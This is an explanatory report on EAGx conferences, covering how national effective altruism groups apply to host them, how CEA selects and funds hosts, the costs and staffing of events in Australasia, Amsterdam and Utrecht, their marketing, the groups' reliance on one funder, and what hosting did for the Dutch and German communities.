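# EAGx conferences and the national effective altruism groups that host them

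## What an EAGx conference is and how a local group becomes its host

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good and then act on it, mainly through their careers and donations. Many work on global poverty, animal suffering or threats to humanity's survival. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's largest conferences, an online forum and introductory courses, and supports EA groups around the world.

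Some of those groups are based at a university or in a city. A national group, such as EA Netherlands or EA Germany, supports the EA community across a country. It may run introductory programmes, help the smaller groups and organise events. CEA pays for staff at selected city and national groups through the Community Building Grants (CBG) programme.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) organises three EA Global (EAG) conferences a year, in San Francisco, London and New York, with over 3,000 attendees between them, according to its job advertisement *Associate and Senior Associate roles with the Events Team* (2026). An EAGx is a regional conference that local people organise under the same brand with CEA's support. The "x" comes from TEDx, the local version of the TED talks. EA Summits, which CEA introduced in 2024, are smaller and cheaper events that mainly serve newcomers.

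| | EA Global | EAGx | EA Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | CEA | Local team, with CEA's money, tools and advice | Local team, with a small grant and light oversight |
| Audience | People from all over the world who act on EA ideas or plan to | People from the region who know the core ideas and want to learn what to do | Newcomers, plus experienced people as mentors |
| Size | About 1,000 or more | 200–1,000 | 30–300 |
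| Length | About three days | Two to three days | Often one day |
| Admission | CEA judges applications | The local team judges applications | Usually no formal application |

All three formats have talks and workshops. Attendees at EAGs and EAGxs tell the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) that they get the most from one-to-ones, which are meetings two attendees arrange through the event app. Summits emphasize one-to-ones less because, according to CEA's *Announcing a new CEA supported local event series*, a meeting between two people who both know little about EA is less likely to be useful and may entrench misconceptions.

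### Ten years of EAGx

The first two EAGx conferences took place on the same day, 30 April 2016, in Boston and Berkeley. Ten years later, CEA counted 67 EAGx conferences and 18 Summits in 20 countries, with more than 24,500 attendees. That total probably counts someone who came to three conferences three times. Summits account for about 2,100 of the attendees, which leaves an average of roughly 330 per EAGx. The largest EAGx, Boston in 2022, had 935. Berlin had hosted five times by then, more than any other city, and the Australasian series had reached eight editions.

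CEA reports that EAGx attendance rose by 20% in 2025, but its own counts show a rise of 13%, from 2,866 people in 2024 to 3,238 in 2025. These counts include a student event in London that CEA treats as similar to an EAGx. Attendance at summits grew faster, from 409 to 1,095, but the 2024 figure came from three pilot events.

CEA planned ten EAGx conferences and at least 22 Summits for 2026, and by the middle of the year it had raised the planned number of Summits to 23. The spring edition of EA Global's *Upcoming conferences* lists EAGx conferences in Mexico City, the Nordic countries and Washington, DC. The later EA Global calendar adds Berkeley, Singapore, India, Oxford, Berlin and Australasia, for a total of nine. The autumn Summits on that calendar included Lusaka, Wellington, Warsaw and Paris.

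In its July 2023 call for hosts, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) explained why it funds these conferences by citing a 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, of people whose work aims at the long-term future. Respondents attributed about half of CEA's impact on them to EAG and EAGx conferences. That figure combines the two series and relies on people's own accounts of what influenced them, so a prospective host can't learn much from it about EAGx alone. CEA also said in the call that most EAGx conferences would not happen unless local organisers stepped forward, which is easier to accept.

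### The application

A group that wants to host starts with a web form, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Apply to run an EAGx or EA Summit*. On its first page applicants give:

- the place, as precisely as they can;
- the region the event would serve, including any neighbouring cities or countries;
- a date, for which "some time in the next year" will do;
- a guess at the number of attendees;
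- a case for the event, in 100 to 500 words;
- anything unusual about the region.

The question about the region matters because an EAGx rarely serves only its host city. EAGxCambridge served the whole of the UK, and EAGxNordics primarily served eight countries, from Iceland to Lithuania. CEA wants the written case to be a frank account of strengths and weaknesses rather than a sales pitch, and it does not expect anyone to spend more than an hour on it. It aims to tell applicants the next steps within one month. A group should still start early, because in 2023 CEA would only consider events at least six months away.

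An older call, from January 2021, explains the later steps most clearly. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) asked promising applicants for a chart of each team member's tasks, then interviewed the core team for an hour. Successful teams had to sign a formal agreement with CEA before they could use the EAGx name. The 2023 call does not mention the agreement, though CEA presumably still sets some terms for using its brand.

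CEA also considers cost when deciding whether to fund an EAGx conference. Conferences in 2024 and 2025 cost from $70,000 to $280,000. CEA gives teams standard resources for estimating their costs, then judges each budget separately. In a comment on a conference schedule from the Centre for Effective Altruism (2025), a member of its events staff explained that a single piece of luck, such as a student organiser who can book a cheap university venue, can change the projected cost by 30%. That difference can decide whether CEA thinks the event is worth funding.

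### Who decides what

Once the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has agreed, the local team chooses the content, decides whom to admit and produces the event. CEA provides funding and support, including its event app. CEA describes this division of labour in *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, and described it in almost the same words in 2023. Ticket prices vary between EAGx conferences, and most have an option to attend for free.

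CEA limits the local team's freedom. Its 2026 job advertisement describes staff who review event plans, speaker line-ups and admissions processes, give feedback on them, and make sure that each event meets CEA's "quality bar". Some of these staff also help on site. Every EAGx conference requires attendees to be at least 18, a condition of CEA's insurance, and to accept a common code of conduct. Each conference also has at least one contact person for attendees with personal or interpersonal problems.

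The local team makes the choices and CEA comments on them. It's hard to say how often CEA overrules a host, but it probably doesn't need to often, since it approves the budget first and has good reason to pick teams whose judgement it trusts.

### What CEA looks for in a host

The fullest public list of criteria comes from the 2023 call, which was for events in 2024. CEA wanted regions with:

- enough interested people for a full conference, approximately 200 or more;
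- an active EA group that could organise it;
- no significant logistical obstacles, such as visa problems for many attendees;
- no clashing EAGx.

An EAGx region can be almost any size. CEA compared the Nordic countries, which had enough people for their own conference, with East Asia, which has about 50 times the population and also had enough for one a year.

Beyond these conditions, CEA said it would favour teams that could work autonomously, meaning teams with events experience (ideally of an EAGx) and teams that were "fiscally independent". A fiscally independent team belonged to an organisation that could accept grants and make payments itself. "A national EA organisation is the ideal here," CEA wrote. It encouraged others to apply anyway, including people with neither events experience nor a registered group.

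The preference favours registered national groups because someone has to sign the venue contract, pay the caterer and employ the organisers. A registered association with a bank account can do all of that in its own name, but when the hosts are a few friends from a university group, CEA usually has to handle the payments or find another organisation that will. In the ideal case, the national group hires the organisers itself. For EAGxBerlin 2026, a listing on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* shows EA Germany hiring a team lead and three or four team members. A national group also outlasts any one conference, so it can keep its supplier contacts and remember what went wrong.

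Groups that already have funding also find it easier to get a conference, partly because they may look like cheaper hosts. According to the CEA staff member who wrote about budgets, projected costs vary widely with a city's cost of living and with whether the region already has "financially supported EA community builders". If CEA already pays a group's staff through a Community Building Grant, part of the apparent saving could come from recording their hours in a different CEA budget.

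CEA does not repeat the 2023 criteria on the first page of its current application form, but there is recent evidence for most of them, either there or elsewhere. The form still gives 200 as the lower end of the usual size for an EAGx. Applicants still state their region and date, which CEA needs to spot clashes, and its staff have said that they coordinate the European conferences in particular to limit overlap. In January 2025 CEA called interested and experienced organisers "an important factor" in favour of a new location. In the same post it listed visa and bureaucratic trouble among the problems it had not expected at some first-time EAGx conferences. CEA's own recent statements provide the least evidence for the fiscal independence criterion, although the Berlin arrangement fits it exactly.

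The main change since 2023 is that CEA now usually expects to support a Summit before an EAGx in places that have never had an event. Applicants who think their region is an exception can write to CEA and explain why.

### Earlier calls

CEA's requirements for hosts have changed considerably in ten years. EA Outreach, then a team within CEA, launched the series in 2016, a year after three EA Global conferences in California, Oxford and Melbourne. It wanted each event to have more than one organiser, if only in case someone dropped out. It also wanted the team to work a few hours a week, and at least one core member to work five hours a day in the last fortnight. Organisers needed a good grasp of ideas such as existential risk and cause neutrality, which means choosing a problem to work on by how much good one can do there. A volunteer who helped applicants that winter listed more than 80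 possible host cities in over 40 countries, about twice the number of countries that had hosted an EAGx a decade later.

By 2021 the terms were more formal and riskier for the host. CEA offered £14,500 per event, and organisers had to cover the rest through tickets and their own fundraising and make sure the conference did not run at a loss. The lead organiser had to have run projects of similar size and complexity, but CEA also wanted the core team of three or four to include one or two less experienced people, so that they could learn. It gave priority to Europe, Asia, Australia and the two coasts of the United States because these had established communities.

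A year later, CEA's offer was more generous. Ollie (2022), who ran its new Community Events Programme, described flexible funding, pay for organisers and, where appropriate, free use of the software that CEA uses for its own conferences. The difference is large for a small group, because under the 2021 terms a bad budget could have cost the hosts their own money.

### When CEA recruits the team

Sometimes CEA, rather than a local group, decides that a region should have an EAGx and then looks for people to run it, as it did in 2026 for the San Francisco Bay Area. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EAGx[Bay Area] Organizer* invited individuals to apply by 28 February for part-time contracts to lead the team or handle content, production, admissions, communications or volunteer coordination. CEA had not yet settled the date or venue when it began recruiting. The event became EAGxBerkeley,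 which the organisers planned for 21–23 August with around 500 attendees.

The method had been used before. The EA Forum's *Conferences* index lists calls from April 2024 for people to help run EAGxIndia and EAGxBerkeley, and one from August 2024 for EAGxSingapore. CEA was already taking applications in 2021, when it told a reader who asked about applying alone that it preferred whole teams but would try to connect her with other applicants.

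Joining a team that CEA assembles for one event is probably the easiest way for an individual to help organise an EAGx, since it requires neither a group nor a bank account. A local group benefits less from this arrangement because the team may disband afterwards, whereas the organisers in Berlin work for the national group.

### The Summit as a trial, and the African case

The Summit-first rule grew out of three pilots in 2024, in Nigeria, Brazil and South Africa. A Summit tests demand and exposes practical problems before anyone commits the money for a full conference.

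EA Nigeria is the clearest example of a group that moved up this way. It held its Summit in Abuja on 6–7 September 2024 with a CEA grant of $25,000. It received 472 applications, admitted 170 people and had 136 attendees. CEA's events staff wrote that many more people came than they had expected, and that the team had worked with little input from them, even building its own application form. In July 2025 EA Nigeria hosted EAGxNigeria, also in Abuja. The organisers had planned to accept 200 people, but they received 917 applications and approved 443, and about 290 people came.

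Brazil also went from a Summit in 2024 to its first EAGx in 2025. In South Africa, CEA found less interest than it had expected, and it announced no EAGx there when it reported on the pilots. Three pilots is a small sample, but the fact that not all of them led to an EAGx is some evidence that a Summit is a real trial. A Summit can also come after an EAGx. The Philippines hosted an EAGx in 2023, and EA Global's *Upcoming conferences* list includes a Summit there in January 2026.

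One objection is that Africa waited far too long, since the series was more than eight years old when the Abuja Summit took place. A commenter wrote under the 2023 call that they had been hearing for a year about a possible EAGx in Sub-Saharan Africa, and that CEA was said to be waiting until the communities there were more developed. They asked what CEA would need to see.

CEA answered that it was exploring the idea with local organisers, and that the case for an event was "relatively clear" if enough people would attend. People in Africa could reach few existing conferences because of distance and visas. But CEA said local growth might have to come first. It also said that South Africa, which had more EA members than most of the continent, was hard for other Africans to enter. Flights within Africa were very expensive, so separate events in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa might make more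 sense than one large conference.

The pilots support some of that caution. CEA overestimated interest in South Africa, and a single continental conference in the country with the most members might have disappointed everyone. But the commenter's impatience about Nigeria looks justified. The Summit drew 472 applications only 14 months after that exchange, and CEA attributed the turnout to years of work by the local team. Still, the number of applications overstates how many people already knew the ideas. EA Nigeria noted that a significant share came from people who had no contact with the community and had heard of the event through Facebook or WhatsApp.

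The criteria caused some of the delay. They require an active group, a couple of hundred interested people and few visa problems, and the first two are harder to build up in a region far from every existing conference. A Summit for 30 people has a much lower threshold. If the format had existed in 2018, Abuja might have hosted an event before 2024.

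## How hosts staff, pay for and run the conference

Organising an EAGx for about 250 people takes roughly ten person-months of full-time work. The Australasian organisers have counted their hours for three years running, and in that time they moved from a large committee to a small paid team. The hours and costs below come from Hutton's *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective*. The costs exclude travel grants to attendees.

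| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 23 | 4 | 6 |
| Total hours | 2,440 | about 1,450 | about 1,580 |
| Hours per organiser | 106 | 363 | 263 |
| Attendees | 279 | 259 | 242 |
| Hours per attendee | 8.7 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Cost per attendee | A$577 | A$655 | A$683 |

Four people ran the 2024 conference for nearly as many attendees as the year before, working 41% fewer hours in total than the 2023 committee of 23. Having fewer people to brief and coordinate probably accounted for some of the reduction. The team grew to six in 2025, partly to add a generalist who could help in different areas, and total hours rose even though attendance fell. Hutton, the team lead, worked about 540 hours that year, a third of the total, while the other five worked between 140 and 250 each.

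The 2024 conference was the first under EA Australia, the national group. Until then, a series of ad hoc committees had run the event, each handing it to the next. With a permanent owner, the organisers could keep their files, accounts and hiring arrangements in one place. EA Australia can also reclaim goods and services tax, which saves about 10% on most expenses. The team could now buy equipment without worrying about who would own it afterwards. It bought a badge printer in 2024, but borrowed laptops from community members to show speakers' slides, which went badly. In 2025 it bought three Chromebooks for about the price of hiring display devices for a weekend.

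The cost per attendee still rose by 18% from 2023 to 2025. Fodor and Sarre (2024), in *Report and Data for EAGxAustralia 2023*, put the direct outlay for 2023 at about A$160,000. Multiplying the cost per attendee by attendance gives about A$170,000 for 2024 and A$165,000 for 2025. The total barely changed, so most of the rise per attendee comes from having 37 fewer attendees. Underlying costs grew a little more than these totals suggest, because the 2023 total includes tax that the committee couldn't reclaim.

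Loughhead, Hutton and colleagues first reported a higher figure for 2024, A$749.50 per attendee, also without travel support. Reclaimed tax would explain most, but probably not all, of the difference from the later figure of A$655. The organisers had spent only A$128,500 of a planned A$223,700 by early December, apparently not counting staff costs. If the rest of the A$749.50 per attendee went on pay, the organisers earned roughly A$45 an hour, and their pay made up about a third of the cost.

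### The Dutch team

EA Netherlands used contractors for EAGxAmsterdam in December 2025. James Herbert, one of its two co-directors, led the team and hired people for production, content and admissions. The production officer was an events professional who had also worked on EAGxUtrecht in 2024. The admissions officer, who also coordinated volunteers, had done the same job in Utrecht and handled 906 applications for Amsterdam. Two outside firms did the marketing. Herbert advises other hosts to hire for relevant experience rather than enthusiasm or familiarity with EA.

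The two models are similar despite their different job titles, since each puts a small paid team under a national group. The Dutch version depends more on whether the same freelancers are available for the next conference. *EA Germany's Strategy for 2025* (Tegeler, 2025) says that EA Germany has also used project teams for EAGxBerlin since 2022, and that the event is now considered one of five annual EAGx conferences.

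Hosting also takes up a group's permanent staff time that may not appear in the conference budget. In a grant report for March to September 2023, EA Philippines said its only full-time community builder spent 5 to 10 hours a week on EAGxPhilippines, and more as the October event approached. That person's salary was paid by a separate grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which funds groups and other projects that support the EA community.

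### What EAGxAmsterdam cost

EAGxAmsterdam had 517 attendees and cost €387 per attendee, compared with a target of €520 and €586 in Utrecht. The attendance and cost per attendee imply a total of about €200,000. But *EA Netherlands*, the group's annual review (Herbert and mariekedev, 2026), gives both the €387 figure and a total of about €181,000, which would be €350 per attendee.

| | Conference retrospective | Annual review |
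|---|---|---|
| Total | about €200,000 | about €181,000 |
| Venue and catering | about €140,000 (70%) | €121,000, listed as "venue" |
| Contractors | about €46,000 (23%) | €46,000 |
| Everything else | about €14,000 | about €14,000 |

The two accounts differ only in the first line, so the €19,000 gap must come from that line. The review may have left out part of the catering, or the venue's final bill may have been lower than expected. Neither account explains the gap, so it is safest to say that the conference cost between €181,000 and €200,000.

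Amsterdam was cheaper than Utrecht on either figure. Utrecht cost €586 for each of its 380 attendees, or about €223,000 in total. At the same total cost, Amsterdam's larger attendance would have brought the cost per attendee down to €431. Higher attendance therefore accounts for more than three-quarters of the fall to €387, and lower spending for the rest. Venue and catering costs fell even though the event grew, which Herbert and mariekedev put down to better negotiation.

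The conference cost about as much as everything else the group did. EA Netherlands spent about €197,000 on its own operations in the same grant period. That included €135,000 to pay two co-directors for four days a week each, €20,000 for evaluation, €18,000 for marketing, €6,000 for the Amsterdam office and €5,000 for supporting local organisers.

That second budget could include some of the conference's real cost. It pays the salary of the co-director who led the conference team, and its marketing line covers contracts with the two firms that promoted the event. The firms also advertised the group's introductory course, so only part of the €18,000 could be a conference cost. Even the full amount would add €35 per attendee, and the co-director's time could add more.

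### Did the advertising work?

Applications rose from 570 for Utrecht to 906 for Amsterdam. Herbert called professional marketing the biggest change between the two events and wrote that it had paid for itself many times over. When a reader asked how he knew, he said he couldn't cleanly attribute the increase to marketing, but his best guess was that it explained 30–35% of the extra applications, with a plausible range of 20–50%.

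The main campaign ran on Instagram. In 2024 a student with no experience of paid advertising had run the ads, at €0.63 per click. The agency got this down to €0.50 in 2025, and it also collected email addresses through a form that opened inside the app with the person's name and address already filled in. The campaign went as follows:

- About 50,000 people saw the ads.
- They clicked about 6,000 times.
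- 709 people submitted the form.
- 612 of them entered an automated sequence of two emails with links to the application page.
- The emails produced about 30 to 40 visits to that page.

The last step casts doubt on the estimate, because 20–50% of the 336 extra applications would be 67 to 168. The emails led to only 40 visits, so even if every visit had produced an application, the share would be 12%. Herbert assumed that 5–15% of the 709 leads applied, which gives 35 to 105 applications. But for the rate to be much above 5%, some people must have found the application page without using the links. Some surely did, though it's hard to believe that they outnumbered the people who clicked.

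The attendee survey also suggests a small effect. Of the 98 people who answered the question, about two (2%) said they had heard of the event through Instagram ads and about three (3%) through LinkedIn. Herbert has some reason to warn against taking these figures at face value. Newcomers who arrived through an ad may be less likely to fill in a survey, and someone who saw an ad and later heard about the conference from a friend will credit the friend.

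He also thinks LinkedIn posts and campus posters brought in a few dozen applications at most. Adding those to the 40 brings the share to perhaps 25%, the bottom of his range, but not to 50%. A share of 10–25% fits the evidence better. The move to Amsterdam, which is better known than Utrecht, could explain much of the rest.

The ads may still have been worth buying. If they brought in 40 applicants who attended at the same rate as everyone else, about €3,200 of advertising produced 23 attendees, at €140 each before the agency's fee. The claim that the marketing paid for itself is weaker. Extra attendees lower the average cost per person, but they also need food and space. They save the funder money only if their tickets, at about €120 each, bring in more than they add to the bill.

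Other hosts could easily find out whether the ads led to applications. Herbert suggests comparing the 709 email addresses with the list of applicants. The Dutch team couldn't track this directly because the EA Global website, which takes the applications, doesn't support the tracking code that would link an ad to an application. The team also made a mistake when it put the code on its own page.

The Australasian team also found it hard to tell which marketing worked. The clearest result came from writing to selected people on LinkedIn. This brought in seven attendees who the team believes would not otherwise have come, and cost about A$160 for each of them.

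### What went wrong

The worst problem in Amsterdam was noise. The areas for one-to-ones were too loud for a serious conversation, and sound leaked between rooms. The team had aimed for 450 attendees, and its success in attracting people caused some of the noise, but a host can check a venue's acoustics before signing a contract. The December date was also unpopular because it clashed with exams and holidays, and satisfaction with the date fell from 4.30 to 4.07 out of 5. The organisers forgot to schedule meetups for people of colour, queer people and neurodivergent people.

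Some failures involved systems the hosts did not control. Attendees in Amsterdam gave Swapcard, the event app, 3.74 out of 5 and complained of bugs, crashes and confusing navigation. In Australia, applications closed early by mistake when the team had meant to extend the deadline. Someone noticed in the morning, New Zealand time, but the CEA staff who manage the website were many time zones away, and the form stayed closed until late that evening. Hutton thinks some people never applied as a result. Another fault stopped people from registering in the last days before the conference, while they were still receiving emails with instructions to register immediately.

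Two of the three Australian conferences before 2025 had problems with nut allergens, and the 2024 team also struggled with dietary labels. For 2025 the organisers made the whole menu vegan and nut-free, tasted the food in advance and wrote to everyone who had reported a dietary restriction. The food rating rose from 7.31 to 8.41 out of 10. The organisers also caught several fraudulent applications from people trying to get travel money in advance.

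Admissions are harder to fix. Hutton reports that at least one person, whose last-minute application the team had taken a chance on, had a bad time in 2025 because the conference was too advanced for them. Several other newcomers had a very good experience, so a stricter rule would have shut out people who benefited. Hutton lists how strict admissions should be as an open question, but expects to market the conference slightly more widely next time.

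One partial remedy is to pair newcomers with experienced attendees. A third of registrants signed up in 2025, after the team added the option to the registration form, compared with about a tenth of attendees in 2024. But many pairs never met, mostly because one person was ill or absent or because neither contacted the other.

### The charge of extravagance

Before the Utrecht conference, a member of the Dutch community wrote that they hesitated to invite newcomers. They had heard people describe the previous edition, in Rotterdam in 2022, as extravagant. They thought the events were worth the money, but found this hard to explain to someone drawn to EA by its reputation for efficiency.

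An organiser reassured the critic, saying he tried to avoid looking too fancy by asking whether Britain's National Health Service would spend money on the same thing. The graphic design would cost a few hundred euros. He also argued that a movement gains from looking attractive, and that the total budget was about half of Rotterdam's, with room for almost as many people (700 compared with 750).

The reply is right about total spending but not about cost per person. Utrecht drew 380 people, not 700. If Rotterdam cost about twice as much as Utrecht and filled its 750 places, it cost roughly €590 per attendee, almost exactly the same as Utrecht. The comparison is rough, and Rotterdam's cost per attendee would be higher if it had empty places. But it shows that a modest conference in a half-empty venue can cost as much per attendee as a lavish one that is full, which is why turnout matters so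 much to a host.

A more serious objection is that smaller events serve the same purpose for far less money. The organiser of EA North, a 2025 gathering of 35 people in England, spent £1,765, including pay for 30 hours of work, or £50 per attendee and £11 per new connection. In *12x more cost-effective than EAG*, the organiser argues for many more such events. New Zealand's 2025 EA Summit cost about US$80 per person, excluding organisers' pay and attendees' travel, according to *EANZ Summit 2025 Retrospective*, and the event's budget lists no venue costs.

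Amsterdam's attendees reported ten new connections each, so a connection there cost about €39, roughly three times as much as at EA North. The gap in cost per attendee is much larger. This comparison treats all connections as equal, but a conference that draws people from across Europe can introduce someone to a specialist who would never come to a local meeting. Still, given these figures, an EAGx is hard to defend for an audience that a one-day event could serve.

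### Dependence on one funder

CEA pays for the conferences and, in three of the four main cases, for staff at the national group. EA Netherlands gets most of its money from CEA's programmes. After its best conference yet, it had no confirmed funding for another in 2026 or 2027, and Herbert used the retrospective partly to argue for another.

EA Germany faced a similar problem with its core budget. At the end of 2024, Tegeler and Gruban (2024), in *EA Germany's 2024 report, 2025 strategy and funding*, warned that a cut by CEA could leave a gap of up to €74,000 in 2025, about a fifth of the around €360,000 that the group's core activities had cost in 2024. CEA would not decide until February, and EA Germany had no reserves to keep it going from March if CEA refused to renew its funding. Money for organising EAGxBerlin also helped cover the group's running costs, but that came from CEA too.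 EA Germany was still receiving a Community Building Grant in 2026.

In August 2023, two months before EAGxPhilippines, the EA Infrastructure Fund told EA Philippines that it did not expect to renew the group's grant. Bonoan and Ackary (2024) explain in *EA Philippines needs your help* that the fund was short of money and did not evaluate the group more deeply because it expected to refuse anyway. The fund had decided before the conference took place, so hosting it did not protect the group. EA Philippines received two months of exit funding and hired new leaders, who had to fundraise for their own salaries at an hourly rate 40% below the old one.

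EA Philippines did recover, raising about US$53,500 between April 2024 and March 2025, more than its target. But 82% came from the Meta Charity Funding Circle and 13% from CEA, so it had mostly replaced one main funder with another. EA Barcelona lost its Infrastructure Fund grant for 2026 and did not find a replacement, though it applied to the same funding circle. In *The reality of long term EA community building*, Brennan and Anthony L describe how they stopped doing paid work for the group and handed it over to volunteers.

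According to CEA's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*, in 2026 CEA began to move the evaluation of these grants, which fund national groups, from its Groups team to EA Funds, the part of CEA that includes the Infrastructure Fund. CEA completed most of the 2026 evaluations early to avoid disrupting current grantees, and it doesn't expect to raise the bar for funding. EA Australia, EA Germany and EA Netherlands are on the 2026 list. EA Philippines is not, and the programme remains closed to new applicants.

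The groups will lose most of the other help that came with the money. CEA has ended its regular check-ins and stopped producing new resources for these grantees, who now run their own coordination calls. It expects this may make good community builders harder to recruit and keep. CEA says EAGx has grown well because organisers can repeat a standard model in many places, whereas the best national groups all work differently and depend heavily on their leaders. That is a fair reason to put staff time into conferences, but the conferences rely on those same groups for organisers. If the groups weaken, they could eventually become less able to host.

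With the move, CEA also expects the future head of the Infrastructure Fund to manage the Community Building Grants. EA Netherlands relies on one of these sources for its staff and the other for part of its office, so one person could soon be responsible for funding both.

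## What hosting did for the local communities

National groups hope that an EAGx will strengthen their community beyond the weekend itself. A large conference gives people who have only read about effective altruism a reason to turn up. Members from different cities meet each other, and often people from abroad who already do the kind of work they want to do. Organisers and volunteers get practice at running a large event. Afterwards, the group can invite attendees to its courses, retreats and local meetings.

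It's much harder to show that the conference caused any growth that follows. Attendees are interested before they arrive, and the host is usually running courses and advertisements at the same time. Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey doesn't help much because it combined EAG with EAGx, left out attendees who lost interest, and covered effects on individuals, who may have done nothing for their local group.

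### How one student group used a conference

*Lessons from taking group members to an EAGx conference* (Irene H and Jelle, 2022) describes how they took 16 members of EA Eindhoven, a university group, to EAGxRotterdam in November 2022. The group was only a few months old, and only the two organisers had been to an EA conference before. Rotterdam was an hour away by train.

Well before the conference, the organisers promoted it at their events, spoke individually to the members they thought would benefit most, and held an evening for filling in applications together. Only three people came, but all three applied. Some members applied only after the organisers repeated that students could attend for free and claim travel costs. Anyone who hadn't taken the introductory course had to agree to first study the EA Handbook, a collection of introductory readings.

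About ten people came to two preparation evenings in a student café. Most members were afraid to ask strangers for one-to-ones, so the organisers showed them how and made sure they sent some requests before going home. The organisers recommended meeting each member individually again in the weeks after the conference, and were considering larger projects for members who now knew what they wanted to explore.

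Irene H and Jelle published their account eight days after the conference, when members said they had enjoyed it and had plans, but it was too early to know whether anyone had followed through. The account is more useful as a description of how much a local group can add. A nervous first-year student who has practised asking for meetings, and who expects someone to ask about their plans a few weeks later, will probably get more from the conference than one who comes alone.

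### The Netherlands

The next two Dutch conferences drew 380 people to Utrecht in 2024 and 517 to Amsterdam in 2025. Herbert reports in *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* that 53% of the Amsterdam attendees were at their first EAGx, which would be about 274 people if the percentage holds for everyone. He doesn't say whether the percentage comes from registrations or from the feedback survey, which 159 people answered. He gives no figure for Utrecht, so it isn't clear whether the share of first-timers rose.

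People at their first EAGx may already have encountered EA, and attendees came from across Europe, so some of the 274 can't have joined the Dutch community. Still, half the attendees were new to the format, so the conference clearly wasn't just a gathering of people who had been to one before.

Attendees in Amsterdam made an average of ten new connections each, the same as in Utrecht. Hutton, who led the Australasian team, believes that EAG and EAGx conferences generally count each connection twice, once for each person. If so, Amsterdam's total of about 5,200 could represent as few as 2,600 pairs of people.

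#### The pledges

The conference produced 57 pledges to Giving What We Can (GWWC), which asks people to promise publicly to give away part of their income. Of these, 26 were full pledges to give 10%, and 31 were trial pledges for a smaller share or a limited time. No earlier EAGx had produced as many, and the only EA Global that had produced more was the one in New York in 2025.

GWWC estimated that the 57 people would give about $2.9 million over their lifetimes, or $51,000 each. Even if the trial pledges contributed nothing, the average full pledge would be about $112,000, which is what someone earning $50,000 a year would give in 22 years. The estimate is therefore plausible, though it depends on people keeping their pledges for decades.

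The counterfactual adjustment, which excludes money that people would have given anyway, has a much larger effect. It lowers the figure to $436,000, or 15% of the total. At about $1.17 to the euro, that is roughly twice what the conference cost. But neither Dutch account explains whether GWWC estimated what people would have given without the conference or without GWWC. If it was the second, some of the $436,000 would have come from people who, without the conference, would have pledged online a few weeks later. If that is true of more than half the money, the pledges alone would not cover the cost of the conference.

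Pledges in the whole country give some reason for caution:

| | Full pledges | Trial pledges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGxAmsterdam, December 2025 | 26 | 31 | 57 |
| Netherlands, all of 2025 | 33 | 52 | 85 |
| Netherlands, all of 2024 | not given | not given | 113 |

The Dutch pledge total fell by a quarter in 2025, the year of the record conference. If all 57 conference pledgers lived in the Netherlands, only 28 people there pledged at any other time that year. Some surely lived abroad, so the conference contributed less to the Dutch total and the rest of the year contributed more. The Netherlands also hosted an EAGx in 2024, so the fall doesn't show how a year with a conference differs from a year without one. The booth may have brought forward some pledges that people would have made anyway, but it could equally have prevented a steeper fall.

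The Netherlands still had the highest pledge rate of the major EA communities in 2025, at 4.8 per million inhabitants. Germany's rate was 1.6, although Berlin had hosted an even larger EAGx that October. Herbert and mariekedev give much of the credit for Amsterdam's result to the people who staffed the pledge booth. That seems right, and it is encouraging for other hosts, because they can set up a similar booth more easily than they can build a similar community.

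#### What an independent study found

EA Netherlands also commissioned a study of its own influence, for which researchers from Bath Social & Development Research interviewed 24 people who had been involved with the group over the previous three to four years. The interviewers didn't know which programme they were evaluating and didn't prompt people about particular activities, so interviewees had less reason to flatter the group.

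Twenty of the 24 people linked the group's activities to a clearer idea of what makes work impactful, and 18 linked the group to concrete changes in their career or education. More than half had changed how they donate. Some also said they felt morally burdened by EA's high expectations and anxious about how many people were competing for the same jobs.

This is better evidence than a feedback form, but it concerns the whole group rather than EAGx. The researchers identified a sense of belonging, the introductory course and in-person networking as the critical factors. A conference offers networking, but so do the group's retreats and its shared office in Amsterdam. The study also had 24 interviews and no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 18 would have made the same change anyway.

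The annual review by Herbert and mariekedev includes six stories of people whom the community helped. The stories involve the introductory course, the office, a workshop and a retreat, but none mentions an EAGx. Although the group chose them to show a range of outcomes, not as a representative sample, the absence of its largest event is surprising.

Most of the group's other growth in 2025 also came from sources other than the conference, which took place only in mid-December. Completions of its introductory course rose from 36 to 87 after it began paying for professional advertising. The group estimates that the Dutch community has 750 actively involved members, about 300 of them new in its latest grant period. For 2026, it decided to put more effort into regular in-person events, partly because an EAGx takes place only about every 18 months. Someone who joins after one conference could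 wait more than a year for the next, and needs other events to attend in the meantime.

### Germany

EA Germany describes its programmes as a funnel that leads people from a first visit to its website towards more impactful careers and donations. EAGxBerlin is the last step. In 2024 the numbers looked like this:

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Newsletter | more than 3,800 subscribers |
| Introductory programme (summer) | 22 completed it |
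| Two weekend retreats | about 30–40 at each |
| Career planning programme (summer) | 23 completed it |
| EAGxBerlin | about 500 attended |

The conference is too big to be the end of this funnel. Even if each participant in the other programmes had joined only one and then gone to EAGxBerlin, they would have made up at most about a quarter of its attendees. Most attendees must have come through local groups, earlier programmes, other countries or their own reading. The conference is better seen as a meeting point for the wider community, which EA Germany can use both to find people for its programmes and to send people on from them.

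There is little sign that hosting a conference increased participation in other effective altruism activities. In its April strategy, EA Germany (2025) reported fewer applications for introductory programmes over the previous 12 months. Attendance at its monthly calls for group organisers had fallen from about 15 to fewer than 10, and its latest retreat for organisers drew 16 people, compared with 20 to 30 in the past. The group stopped holding those retreats, handed most of its support for local groups to CEA, and agreed that CEA would run the introductory programme.

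EAGxBerlin kept growing. Its event page, *EAGxBerlin 2025*, reported more than 500 registrations before the conference. Final attendance was above Amsterdam's 517.

Staffing explains part of the contrast. EA Germany had shrunk from 4 to 2.7 full-time posts because of limited funding, trouble finding communications staff and a lack of high-impact opportunities for its general activities. Its communications manager was also on sick leave for all of 2024. A conference with its own grant and project team can do well while the organisation behind it struggles. But the German record also suggests that a conference of 500 people doesn't automatically produce course applicants or local group organisers.

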